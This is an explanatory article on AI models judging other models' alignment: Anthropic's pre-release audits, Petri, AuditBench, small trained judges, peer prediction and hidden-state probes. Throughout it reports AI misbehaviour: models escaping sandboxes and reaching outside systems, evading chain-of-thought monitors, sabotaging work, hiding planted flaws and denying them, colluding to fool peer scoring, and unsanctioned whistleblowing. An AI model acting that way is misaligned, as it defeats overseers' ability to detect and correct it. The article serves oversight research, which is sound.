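# Using one AI model to judge another's alignment: how it works, how far the verdicts can be trusted, and how the judged system can influence its judge

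## What it means for one model to judge another

An AI system is aligned to the extent that it acts as its developers and users intend, even when it has reason to think nobody is checking. To assess this, developers put the system in many situations and review what it does. Other AI models now do much of that reviewing. A model that reads evidence about another system and returns a score or verdict is called a judge. The system it assesses is called the judged system, or the candidate when a company is still deciding whether to release it. Both are usually large language models, which are programs that learned to produce text from enormous amounts of it and can also operate a computer by writing commands.

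Judging a model's alignment is harder than marking a maths test because there is no answer key. A model that behaves well in a thousand tests may be aligned, or it may have behaved well only because it recognised that it was being tested.

### One release, from test to decision

In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic released a model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards, is for vetted customers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the pre-release tests in enough detail to follow the model through them.

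The main test began with about 2,100 seed instructions, each describing a situation worth exploring. A second model, called an auditor (Anthropic's word is "investigator"), used each seed to actively question and test the candidate. It could write the candidate's standing instructions, play the user, invent tools and their results, or rewind a conversation and try another line. In some runs the candidate had real tools on a sandbox, an isolated computer where mistakes should do no damage. Two versions of an older model, Claude Mythos 5, served as auditors, one of them without safeguards. They produced about 4,100 investigations, some containing dozens of separate conversations.

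Claude Mythos 5 also judged the transcripts. It scored each investigation on several dozen dimensions, such as deceiving the user, falsely claiming to have finished a task, or bypassing a step that needed human approval. Scores run up to 10, and the judge leaves a dimension blank where it could not apply. Anthropic averaged the scores and compared them with those of earlier models. The comparison is more informative than the averages themselves, because the seeds deliberately over-represent trouble and a different set would shift every average. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse on overall misaligned behaviour than Claude Opus 5, and better than Mythos 5.

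Human experts read hundreds of the tens of thousands of transcripts. Staff also had reports from internal use, a review of the training data, and the findings of outside testers. One of those testers found that in one of thousands of trials, Fable 5.1 exploited a hole in the tester's sandbox and read files outside it. Anthropic's own tests had not caught this. Anthropic listed other areas where its audit was thin, including very long tasks, several models working together, and languages other than English.

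Anthropic then raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, and released the model. People made the argument behind this decision, and the judge's score was a fairly small part of their evidence. Anthropic attributed the higher rating to greater uncertainty after incidents in which its models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests, not to the audit score. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published the month before, also gives the alignment assessment a limited role, as one of four grounds for thinking that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely. The other three are experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, and an examination of how the company trained the models in question.

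### Why people do not read everything themselves

The cybersecurity incidents show how many transcripts there can be to review. Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts for further cases, according to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and passed 9.2 million to Claude for review. At one minute per transcript, a person would need more than 75 working years to review those 9.2 million, and about 4,000 to review all 481 million.

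A minute is also far too little time to check the work of an AI agent, a system that uses tools to carry out tasks in many steps. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (Zhou, Woo and colleagues, 2026) assembled 20 agents, and the record of a typical run held about 145 events. Reading only the final answer is not enough, because it can be correct even when the reasoning that led to it was faulty. For alignment, the middle of the record is often what matters most. If an agent says it ran the tests, for example, someone has to check whether it did.

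A model judge can flag only the transcripts it is given. Anthropic's earlier search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set from runs that turned out to have had internet access, and that set contained a fourth incident.

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used one model to write half a million questions meant to provoke bad replies from a chatbot, a practice called red teaming. The chatbot had 280 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. A classifier with 1.4 billion parameters, trained to recognise offensive text, flagged 3.7% of the replies, more than 18,000. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) dropped the special training and asked general-purpose models to grade chatbot answers singly, in pairs, or against a reference solution. GPT-4, then among the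 strongest models, agreed with human graders more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another. The method spread quickly because human grading was slow and expensive. But the human graders were choosing the answers they preferred, and people can prefer an answer that deceives them.

### What a judge may see

Two judges with the same name can be doing very different jobs, depending on what their operators show them.

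- A single answer, or two side by side. This is the 2023 set-up. It suits questions like "is this reply offensive?" and is nearly useless for conduct that unfolds over time.
- A long transcript, with every command, tool result and message, as in the Anthropic audit.
- The chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts. Intentions sometimes appear there that never reach the final answer. A model may also learn to keep them out: OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, found that models of its GPT-6 Astra class could evade monitors that read the chain of thought when testers instructed them to.
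- Internal activity, the numbers inside the network as it runs, once other tools have turned them into something readable. Anthropic did this for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, sets out the scale. The judge gives a transcript 1 if a given internal state is absent, and 6 or more if the readouts connect that state to a concrete choice. For the state of treating the situation as a test, 43% of audit transcripts scored 6 or more. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%.
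- Summary signals, with no transcript at all. The judge might learn only that a candidate misbehaved in 1% of familiar tests and 4% of unfamiliar ones, and that its reports about its own conduct matched the logs nine times in ten.

From here on, a meta-evaluator is a judge that uses summary signals, the results of other evaluations, to answer a question about the candidate. Much of the literature uses the term differently. In *PADMÉ*, Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) use meta-evaluation to mean testing the judges. They give a judge two records of an agent's work, one at a time, and check whether the better one gets the higher score. Zhou and colleagues call a model a meta-evaluator when it compares two sets of evaluation code and picks the better. Both papers use the term for assessing the quality of evaluations.

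The Fable 5.1 release included an intermediate case. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 a near-final draft of the alignment assessment and access to internal discussions, and asked whether the draft was fair. Mythos 5 called it accurate but said it left out some gaps in the audit that staff had identified. Mythos 5 was reading evaluation results, but it was judging the report rather than the model.

Chang and colleagues raise a difficulty that applies to either meaning. If people do not know whether to trust a judge, having a second model judge it only moves the problem to the second model, since nothing guarantees that model is trustworthy either.

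### What people do with the verdict

The mildest use is to measure. A developer wants to know whether the new model is better or worse than the old one, and a judge that makes the same mistakes on both can still get the ordering right. (It goes wrong if the new model happens to be better at exploiting those mistakes.)

Verdicts can also decide whether a model is released. In late September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. OpenAI's head of safety systems said that in alignment testing the model deceived more readily than earlier models and was more inclined to overstep its task. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, agreed with the decision but objected that a private company had made it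 alone. A release decision requires more than a ranking of models. Someone has to choose a pass mark, and a judge that is too lenient lets a bad model through.

The third use is training. In reinforcement learning, a system tries many responses and training strengthens the ones that receive the highest reward, so a developer can use the judge's score as the reward. Perez and colleagues did this in 2022 to train a model that wrote questions for a chatbot, though they didn't train the chatbot itself. The more offensive a classifier rated the chatbot's reply, the more reward the question-writer received. In the most aggressive setting, its questions drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time. Questions about being invisible worked very well, and training reinforced them until 78% of the model's questions contained the word "invisible". A candidate that trains against a judge is under the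 same kind of pressure to repeat whatever scores well.

### The vocabulary of measurement

Suppose researchers test a judge on 1,000 transcripts. The researchers planted a hidden flaw in the model that produced them, so that 50 would contain misbehaviour.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | The correct answer against which researchers check a verdict | They know which 50 transcripts are bad, because they planted the flaw |
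| Reliability | Whether the judge gives the same verdict when it judges the same thing again | On a second pass it repeats 980 of its 1,000 verdicts |
| Validity | Whether the verdict measures what people say it measures | A judge that reacts to swearing is not measuring deception, however steady its scores |
| Sensitivity | The share of real misbehaviour that the judge flags | It flags 40 of the 50 bad transcripts: 80% |
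| False-positive rate | The share of harmless cases that the judge flags | It flags 95 of the 950 harmless ones: 10% |
| AUROC | The chance that the judge scores a random bad case above a random good one; 0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect | At 0.9, the bad transcript of a random pair looks worse to the judge nine times in ten |
| Calibration | Whether events given a probability of, say, 70% happen about 70% of the time | Of 20 transcripts it calls 70% likely to be bad, 14 are |

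Most judges produce a score, and people choose the threshold above which it counts as a flag. Lowering the threshold increases both sensitivity and the false-positive rate, so the judge misses less but raises more false alarms. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance over all possible thresholds, which makes it useful for comparing judges.

AUROC can also make a judge look more useful than it is, because it takes no account of how rare misbehaviour is. The judge in the table raises 135 flags, of which 40 are real, and that is tolerable. But in its own internal use, Anthropic found Fable 5.1 working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the completions (single model outputs) it monitored. At that rate, a million completions contain at most 100 real cases. The same judge, with the same AUROC, would catch about 80 of them at most and raise roughly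 100,000 false alarms.

Reliability is the easiest of these properties to check, but it doesn't guarantee validity, though people are tempted to confuse the two. A judge can be wrong the same way every time. When Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 two very similar answers and then swapped their order, its verdict stayed the same only 65% of the time. Adding a few worked examples to the instructions raised that to 77.5%, but the researchers warned that greater consistency might not mean greater accuracy.

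The hardest part of evaluating judgments about alignment is establishing the ground truth, which in many studies is simply a person's opinion. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) tested 37 models as judges, each with five sets of instructions, on 534 items labelled by one human annotator. This approach is reasonable for harmful text, which a careful reader can recognise, but if a deception fools the annotator, the label will be wrong. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting flaws themselves, though a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arose on its own.

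Researchers draw very different conclusions from this. Some argue that a small judge, trained separately for the purpose, can judge alignment adequately from a few well-chosen signals. Others think that only a strong model that investigates for itself has much chance of finding what a capable candidate conceals. Still others hold that no model, however good, can certify that another system is aligned.

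## The case for a small, separately trained judge

Supporters of small judges argue that deceiving a user is harder than noticing the deception, because the deceiving model has to invent something false, fit it to what the user already knows and keep the story consistent. If noticing a fault does take less ability than committing or hiding it, a small model trained only to notice faults may be enough to judge a model many times its size.

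Such a judge would also be cheap to run. Depending on who hosts it, it can cost as little as one three-thousandth as much as a leading commercial model, so a developer could apply it to every output instead of a sample. A team that trains its own judge also chooses every training example, whereas an outside auditor who rents one from an AI company can't inspect its training or be sure that it is itself aligned. Researchers have another reason to want their own judge, which is that companies retire their models, and nobody can repeat a measurement once the judge is gone. *Emergent Misalignment Needs a Reproducible Judge* argues that experiments on deliberately misaligned models have become cheap to run but are useful only if the judge is reproducible.

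Small models already do related work. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) says they appeal for safety monitoring because they are easy to retrain and to add to a main model that keeps changing. Its example is Anthropic's classifiers against jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a chatbot out of its safeguards. Anthropic trains the classifiers from a written list of rules. That works for content people can describe in advance, but it is much less clear that anyone can describe misalignment in advance.

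### Is judging easier than doing?

The general claim that judging an answer is easier than producing one has decent support. Most people can pick out a name from a list even when they could not have recalled it unaided. *The Future of Facts* (2026) gives a reason to expect the same of language models, which is that judging a statement true or false takes one choice among a few words, while writing an answer takes a long series of choices, each of which can go wrong. Models can also prefer a stronger model's answers to their own without being able to match them. Computer science has a more precise version of the idea. Checking a completed sudoku takes moments, even when the puzzle is so large that filling it in may take longer than anybody can wait.

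But a sudoku checker can see the whole grid, and a judge may not see everything the agent did. If an agent falsely reports that it ran the tests, a judge needs very little ability to catch the lie when it has the command log, but may have no way to catch it otherwise. A deceptive model also tries to make bad behavior look good. So how much easier judging is than doing depends heavily on the evidence, and a model that can hide evidence can remove much of that advantage.

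*Variation in Verification* (2025) compares GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-7B, a model of 7 billion parameters, as checkers of other models' solutions to problems. The small checker was about as useful as the large one on very easy problems, on very hard ones, and on solutions by strong models. On the hard problems, the two were close because GPT-4o also did poorly, so that result is little support for using a small judge.

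### How to build one

In May 2026 a researcher tried to build a small alignment judge using emergent misalignment, in which models trained to write insecure code without warning the user often begin to misbehave on requests unrelated to code. Such a model has a known fault, so the researcher could test whether a judge recognises that fault in an unfamiliar setting. The work had four steps.

1. Make a misaligned model. The researcher took Gemma 3, an open model from Google with 12 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on 5,000 examples of insecure code.
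2. Make a control. A second copy went through the same process with 5,000 examples of secure code. Both copies had now had extra training on code, and only one had learned from bad code.
3. Train the judge. This was Gemma 2, an older model with 2 billion parameters, fitted with a regression output: a final layer that returns one number in place of text. The researcher trained it on roughly 1,800 leftover code examples, labelled 100 if insecure and 0 if secure. A second judge started from Llama 3.2, a 3-billion-parameter model from Meta.
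4. Test it away from code. Both 12-billion-parameter copies answered everyday safety questions, such as whether deli meat is safe in pregnancy if it looks fresh. The small judges scored the answers, and so did Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger model working from written instructions.

The misaligned copy framed risks differently from the control, often late in the answer, but seldom recommended anything obviously dangerous. On answers like these, Sonnet gave both copies low scores of about 15. The Gemma judge gave 47 to the misaligned copy and 12 to the control, and the Llama judge gave 82 and 35. Gemma 2 without the special training could not tell the copies apart, so the Gemma judge's ability to do so came from that training.

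Those scores make the judge look better than it was. Over the full set of questions, the difference between the copies was statistically significant but small by the usual convention, which divides the gap between two averages by the spread of the scores. A gap of 35 points on a 100-point scale would count as large, so it can't have been typical. If the real gap was 0.3 standard deviations, which counts as small, and the scores were bell-shaped, the AUROC would be about 0.58, far too low to support a verdict against any single answer.

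It might still be enough to compare two models. With 200 answers from each, a gap of that size would be about three times its standard error, because the random variation averages out. This is probably the best use for a cheap judge, since it can score thousands of answers for very little money. But the comparison needs a harmless model that is identical to the candidate except for the fault, and a developer assessing a new model doesn't have one. The obvious substitute is the previous release, which differs in many other ways.

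### What the judge had actually learned

The researcher added the control after an earlier failure. An earlier set of models had been trained on medical advice, with the share of bad advice ranging from 0% to 100%, and there was reason to think a judge could learn to detect even the low shares. In small Llama models, training on 5% bad advice had moved internal activity 28% of the way to where training on 100% bad advice moved it. General-purpose judges that read the answers detected little until at least half the advice was bad. So the researcher trained a Gemma 2 judge on the answers and measurements of that internal shift, hoping it would detect what the other judges missed.

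The judge did impressively well at first. Then the researcher tried it on the harmless copy, which had been fine-tuned on secure code. It flagged that copy's code as often as the misaligned copy's, and on the everyday questions it flagged the harmless copy more often. The judge had learned to detect fine-tuning, and nothing in the original test could have exposed this. Anyone who trains a judge by contrasting altered models with unaltered ones faces the same problem, because every new candidate is an altered model.

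The final judge had a different weakness, which showed up in a test on coding requests. It ranked the misaligned copy's code as worse in about 66% of pairs, against 64% for Sonnet, but it was partly matching patterns from its training set. None of the training examples contained "eval" or "exec", commands that run text as a program and are dangerous if an outsider can supply the text. When the control copy wrote a flaw of this type, the judge missed it and Sonnet caught it. The training examples labelled secure also included passwords such as "password", which the judge accepted. Sonnet objected to them, so some of its apparent false alarms were real flaws in mislabelled code. A judge trained on those labels is scored as correct when it repeats their mistakes.

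Adding good and bad medical advice to make the training more varied did not fix this. The judge did no better on code and much worse on everyday questions. The good and bad advice differed in style as well as content, and the judge seems to have learned to tell them apart by style.

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness with far more data, using 153,581 training examples to fine-tune a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model as a judge of misbehaviour. Training on unsafe code alone cut the share of unsafe code it missed from 59% to zero, with only 3% false alarms. But the same judge missed 86% of specification gaming in code, where a model exploits a loophole in the task or its scoring instead of doing the work. Training on all the examples made the judge worse at catching this fault, which was new to it. It missed 70% of cases, compared with 49% for the untrained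 model. Training on sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a hint or a user's opinion, produced a judge that missed little misbehaviour of any kind but flagged between 64% and 93% of harmless cases. An 8-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern.

Training a separate judge for every known fault and running them all seems right for those faults, since the judges cost so little. But this doesn't cover faults that nobody listed. Specification gaming is a good example, because it exploits loopholes that the people who set the task did not see.

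### Giving the judge to an investigator

In June 2026 the same researcher tried the Gemma judge in a more modest role, as a tool for a stronger model. A Claude Sonnet model investigated targets from Anthropic's *AuditBench*, a collection of models with planted hidden behaviours, and could use the judge to score anything a target wrote. The researcher hoped the scores would steer the investigation in the right direction early and so shorten it.

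The judge first needed more training, because what it had learned from code did not carry over. It trained on 413 more examples, scored by Sonnet 4.5, from models with four of the hidden behaviours. This brought its AUROC for detecting whether a behaviour had appeared to 0.77. The extra training also removed part of the judge's original appeal, because a judge trained on a rented model's scores is likely to inherit that model's blind spots.

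Across about 700 investigations, the investigator used the judge in every one where it was available. Without instructions on when to consult it, the investigator called the judge about seven times per investigation, starting about a quarter of the way through. The judge was giving second opinions, since 98% of those calls scored a reply that the investigator had just elicited to test its own theory. When the researcher instructed the investigator to consult the judge early, the number of calls more than doubled, but the average investigation went from 40 rounds to about 48 and cost 17% more. The success rate rose from 48% to 60% in a small first sample, but the overall gain disappeared when the researcher ran more investigations.

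The judge had a clear effect on the investigation of two of the seven behaviours in the larger sample, helping with one and hurting with the other. It helped the investigator find "reward wireheading", in which a model goes after its reward signal directly, a behaviour the investigator had struggled to find alone. But it led the investigator away from the right answer on a secret loyalty, which the investigator had usually found without help. Both behaviours were in the judge's training data. For two behaviours that were not in that data, the judge made no significant difference, even with a dozen or more calls per investigation. The researcher concluded that the judge helps only with behaviours it has trained on, and only when the investigator is stuck.

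That reading is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. As further support, the researcher compared two behaviours that the unaided investigator found about 32% of the time. With the judge, the rate rose by 16 percentage points for the behaviour in the judge's training data and fell by 16 for the other. There were 25 investigations per behaviour, so each change amounts to four investigations and could easily be due to chance.

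The result on cost is firmer. The investigator accounted for 97% to 99% of the bill and the judge for about 0.02% at most. A cheaper judge could therefore save a meaningful amount only by shortening the investigation, which it didn't do.

### Scoring answers by what they reveal about other answers

A weak judge can also be used without asking it for a verdict. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapts peer prediction, a method for getting honest answers from crowds of people when nobody knows the right answer.

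Several models answer the same question. A small model, called the expert, then estimates how likely it is that one of them (the target) wrote what it wrote. It does this once without help and once after reading the answer of another model (the source). The source earns points according to how much its answer improved the estimate:

$$S_s = \sum_t \sum_j \left[\log P_j(A_t \mid A_s) - \log P_j(A_t)\right]$$

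Here $A_s$ is the source's answer, $A_t$ is the target's, and $P_j$ is the probability that expert $j$ assigns. The sums run over all targets and all experts. Suppose an expert gives the target's answer a probability of 2% without seeing the source's answer and 10% after seeing it. This adds log 5, or about 1.6, to the source's score. If a misleading answer had lowered the probability to 1%, it would have subtracted about 0.7. Every model serves as both source and target. In practice, the expert also sees three earlier questions with both models' answers, so it can learn how each tends to respond.

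The reason this should reward honesty is a result from information theory. Assume that all the models and experts share the same beliefs about how the answers relate to one another. A source's expected score is then proportional to the mutual information between its answer and the others', meaning how much one tells you about the other. Write $\sigma(A_s)$ for what the source reports if it distorts its real answer. Then

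$$I(\sigma(A_s); A_t) \leq I(A_s; A_t)$$

because altering an answer can destroy information about the other answers but can't create any. If everyone else is honest, a source therefore gains nothing by lying. The shared beliefs are an unrealistic assumption, as Qiu and colleagues say themselves. They prove a weaker version without it: if the models and experts are numerous, come from the same population and disagree only within limits, the most that a liar can expect to gain is small.

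The inequality also has a loophole, because the method rewards informative answers whether or not they are honest. A model that always reports the exact opposite of what it believes loses no information, so an expert that has worked out the pattern can predict just as well from its answers as from honest ones.

The experiments were more encouraging. Qiu and colleagues used 37,079 questions from 85 subjects, instructed some models to give false but convincing answers, and measured how well peer prediction scores separated those models from honest ones. A model asked to grade the answers directly did worse than guessing when the deceivers were 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction improved as the size gap widened, and still worked when the deceiver was more than 100 times larger than the expert. The researchers explain this by comparing the expert to a juror hearing a witness. The less the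 juror can work out alone, the more honest testimony helps and the more damage false testimony does. The same trend appeared with a model that had learned to mislead people during ordinary training on human feedback.

The researchers also used the scores for training. An 8-billion-parameter model that had learned to deceive recovered most of its lost accuracy when it was trained on rewards from an expert with only 135 million parameters.

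The detailed results follow the trend less neatly. An expert of 360 million parameters scored the honest copy of a 3-billion-parameter model above the deceptive copy on 80% of questions, which is consistent with the theory. But a 7-billion-parameter expert did equally well on a model less than a quarter of its size, and a 3-billion-parameter expert judging a 7-billion-parameter model scored the honest copy higher on only 44% of questions, which is below chance. The correlation between a model's score and its accuracy also varied by subject, from about 0.8 in mathematics to close to zero in the humanities and negative in general knowledge.

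Collusion is a more serious problem, and the theorems don't cover it. With four models and a 7-billion-parameter expert, the scores favoured the deceivers as soon as they made up half the group. A much smaller expert did better, though not consistently once three of the four models were lying.

The main obstacle to using peer prediction to judge alignment is that the other models may have no evidence about the answer. Four models that attempt the same physics problem all have some. But if an auditor asks a candidate whether it disabled a log last Tuesday, the other models' answers carry no information because they were not there, so the truth and a lie would earn the same score. Peer prediction might be more useful for checking the judges. Several could read the same transcript, and each could be scored on how well its report predicts the others'. None of these experiments tested this, and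 it would still need most of the judges to be honest.

### Reading a verdict from hidden states

A small model whose written verdicts are poor may still have useful information in its hidden states, the numbers that each of its layers produces for every word or part of a word. A probe is a simple classifier trained to make predictions from those numbers.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, collected a model's answers to maths and science problems and had the much larger DeepSeek-V3 grade them from 1 to 5 on qualities such as logic and factual accuracy. They gave the same grading instructions to models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, but trained probes on these models' hidden states instead of using the grades the models wrote. The probes were often trained on fewer than 100 examples per grade. In separating good answers from bad, they reached F1 scores of 80%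 to 90%, where F1 combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct. On the full five-point scale they scored 50% to 60%. On most tasks this was more than 20 points better than asking the same small model for a grade.

Li and colleagues take this as evidence for what they call semantic capacity asymmetry, the hypothesis that evaluating an answer requires much less capacity than generating one. But they measured agreement with DeepSeek-V3 on maths and science, so a good probe learns to miss the same errors that DeepSeek-V3 misses. None of the answers came from a model that was trying to deceive.

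There is also some doubt about how much hidden states add. According to *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), ten simple features of the visible text can predict correctness at least as well as a probe, and labels assigned by rough rules can create a false signal. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) puts the gain from hidden states at about three percentage points or less. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026), later retitled *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, at first reported a strong signal in models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Even then, a probe fitted to school science questions failed on questions that play on popular misconceptions.

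*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* suggests that a model's decision to refuse a question or make up an answer must leave a trace inside the model, because the decision is its own. The model may have no record of whether an answer is correct, since that depends on the world. The same reasoning applies to alignment. If a candidate knowingly lies, the trace of that decision would be in the candidate's hidden states, not in those of a small judge that reads the transcript afterwards.

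In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes to read a model's hidden states, using 163,016 transcripts labelled by whether the model had knowingly said something false. To monitor an agent, they add a question after each action, such as whether the agent did anything the user had not asked for. They then supply the answer and read the agent's hidden states at that point. On an agent with 397 billion parameters, with the false-positive rate held at 1%, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps in a secret task than a strong model that read the transcript, at a fraction of the cost.

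This is the best result for a small, separately trained judge, and its training data is public. But the probe is small only because the candidate does most of the computation. All of the probes did far worse on the smallest model in each family, and an outside auditor who can't see a candidate's internal activity can't use one.

Whether a probe catches a lie also depends on what the candidate represents as true at that moment. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional company, to deny doing so, and to behave normally with users of the free version. The probe caught 94% of the model's false denials to business customers, but 2% of the same denials when free users asked about the same goal.

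## The case for a strong model that investigates

A judge can score only what the candidate has already done, and some flaws never show up in ordinary use. One model in AuditBench, Anthropic's collection of deliberately flawed models, only praises Anthropic's researchers but behaves normally with everyone else. An auditor could read a million of its conversations with other people and find nothing wrong. The auditor has to think of claiming to work at Anthropic to catch the flaw.

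People who favour strong auditors suspect that much misalignment is like this. Anthropic warned in 2025 of models that are "right for the wrong reasons", which show people what they want to see while knowingly going against their intentions. If a flaw appears only with a certain user, tool or temptation, finding it takes a deliberate and skilled search. The auditor must guess what the flaw might be, build a situation that would reveal it, notice a slightly odd answer and think of a good follow-up. If the target (the model under audit) is an expert programmer, the auditor must also write code that an expert would believe is real.

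There is good evidence that somebody has to investigate, but the evidence that the investigator has to be a large model is weaker, and some of it suggests otherwise.

### How Petri runs an audit

The best-known automated auditor is Petri, which Anthropic released as open-source software in October 2025. A Petri audit starts from a seed, a short instruction in plain English. Suppose the seed is to test whether a model that discovers wrongdoing at work will report it to outsiders without permission. The auditor model plans a scenario and writes the target's standing instructions, perhaps that it is an assistant with access to email and files at a small company. It then plays the user and gives the target a dull task, such as summarising documents for tomorrow's meeting.

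None of those documents exists, so when the target opens one, the auditor writes its contents on the spot and puts evidence of the wrongdoing deep in the notes. If the target tries to send an email, the auditor writes the confirmation too. The auditor has 30 turns by default. A judge model then scores the transcript. *Inspect Petri*, Meridian Labs' documentation for the current version, lists 38 scoring dimensions, and the judge has to justify each score in writing, citing particular messages. Researchers use the scores to decide which transcripts to read themselves.

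Anthropic ran this scenario on several models, and some tried to blow the whistle. It then changed one detail at a time. The models reported less when their instructions gave them less freedom to act or when the company's leaders were not involved. Some still tried to report "wrongdoing" that was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. Anyone who had judged only the original transcripts might have concluded that these models had strong consciences. Anthropic suspected that they were partly following the plot of a familiar story, and it could test this only by changing the scenario.

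Petri is now in its third major version. Anthropic has handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that the tool does not belong to a company whose models it tests. The new version separates the auditor from the target, so users can modify either one, and works with Bloom, a tool for testing a single behaviour in depth. Meridian Labs also changed the software so that an audit no longer crashes when a judge refuses to score a transcript, but the score is still missing, and refusals are probably most common on the worst transcripts.

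Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. It runs an internal version for the main audit, like the one of Mythos 5.1 described earlier. In at least one system card, it also reports comparisons with other companies' models, made with the public version. In the comparisons for Claude Mythos Preview, models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all scored the transcripts, according to a third-party summary titled *Petri*. Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on the main audit, ahead of Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5.

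### How far people have checked it

Developers use Petri widely, but people have done surprisingly little to check its judge. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) labelled 65 transcripts by hand for whether the target had voiced a suspicion that it was being tested. A judge that scored only this question matched their labels better than Petri's default judge, which scores every dimension in one pass. But at least one version of the judge had already flagged each of the 65 transcripts, so this check could not reveal cases that every version had missed. They kept the default judge for the overall score for concerning behaviour, and did not check that score against human judgements.

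A better test of the whole process is to run it on models with a known fault. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to hide the sabotage. They added two harmless versions and ran Anthropic's usual audit on all five, using about 2,100 transcripts from some 700 seeds. A researcher who did not know which models were which had two hours to read the results and identified all five correctly.

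Without the researcher, the automated process would have exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor drew out sabotage from all three, including two that sabotaged openly in fewer than 1% of responses on ordinary users' coding work. Reports on single transcripts almost always described the sabotage correctly. But the system lost the evidence when it condensed thousands of transcripts into one report and a set of averages. All five models, including the harmless ones, misbehaved erratically in small ways, and for two saboteurs this obscured the serious cases. The researcher found those cases by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

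Treutlein and colleagues point out that the automated audit would have caught every saboteur if the harmless models had been as well behaved as the released Sonnet 4.5. That is reassuring about this kind of saboteur in a well-behaved family of models, but less so about a saboteur that tries to hide, which the researchers did not test.

### AuditBench and its hidden flaws

AuditBench does include models that hide things. Anthropic started from Llama 3.3, an open 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, and gave each copy one of 14 flaws. Some flaws, such as flattering the user, show up constantly, while others are rare or faint, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions.

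Half of the models learned their flaw from 3,000 conversations that displayed it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned it from 40,000 invented documents about tests in which the model had supposedly shown the flaw. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, the models trained on documents confessed about 51% of the time on prompts meant to extract a confession, and those trained on conversations about 9%. Anthropic therefore trained the models not to confess, using one of two methods. The milder method used only good replies that didn't reveal the flaw. The harsher one also penalised confessions, and reduced the rate to about 2% or less. Combining fourteen flaws with two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them produced 56 models.

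The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models. It questioned a target until it had written 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), then made ten guesses at the flaw. Another model decided whether any of the guesses was right. Anthropic repeated this 16 times for every target and every set of tools.

| What the investigator could use | Investigations that found the flaw |
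|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, and one of three ways to make the target write something other than a normal reply | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| The same three, with a helper model that writes many varied prompts and runs them all | 51.6% to 58.0% |
| Chat, and the results of a Petri audit | 30.9% |
| Chat, and "honesty steering", which changes the target's internal activity to make it more truthful | 22.3% |

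Three of the tools made no difference until a helper model operated them. Anthropic calls this the tool-to-agent gap. A tool may reliably bring out evidence when researchers test it alone, but still not help an investigator that has to decide when and how to use it.

The investigator often didn't use the tool it was given. One of the three tools had the target continue raw text outside the usual chat format. This worked very well on models trained on documents, but the investigator never tried it in two thirds of the investigations where it was available. With another tool, the investigator could force the target to begin a reply with chosen words, but it tended to choose words the target would probably have used anyway.

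Tools could also distract the investigator. When it had summaries from Petri, it questioned the target about a third as often, and in half of these investigations it asked about ideas from the summaries, such as a drive for self-preservation, which it almost never raised by itself. The standard Petri seeds lean towards sabotage, and most of the planted flaws were unrelated to it. Even so, Petri more than doubled the detection of one flaw, a habit of giving in to users who are wrong, from 17 investigations in 64 to 41. Detection of another, withholding information from users who might harm animals, fell from 60 to 37. The small judge in the previous section had a similarly mixed effect when an investigator used it as a tool.

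Sometimes the investigator had the evidence but misread it. One model becomes increasingly peppy as a conversation goes on. The Petri summaries described this directly, but the investigator attributed it to sycophancy.

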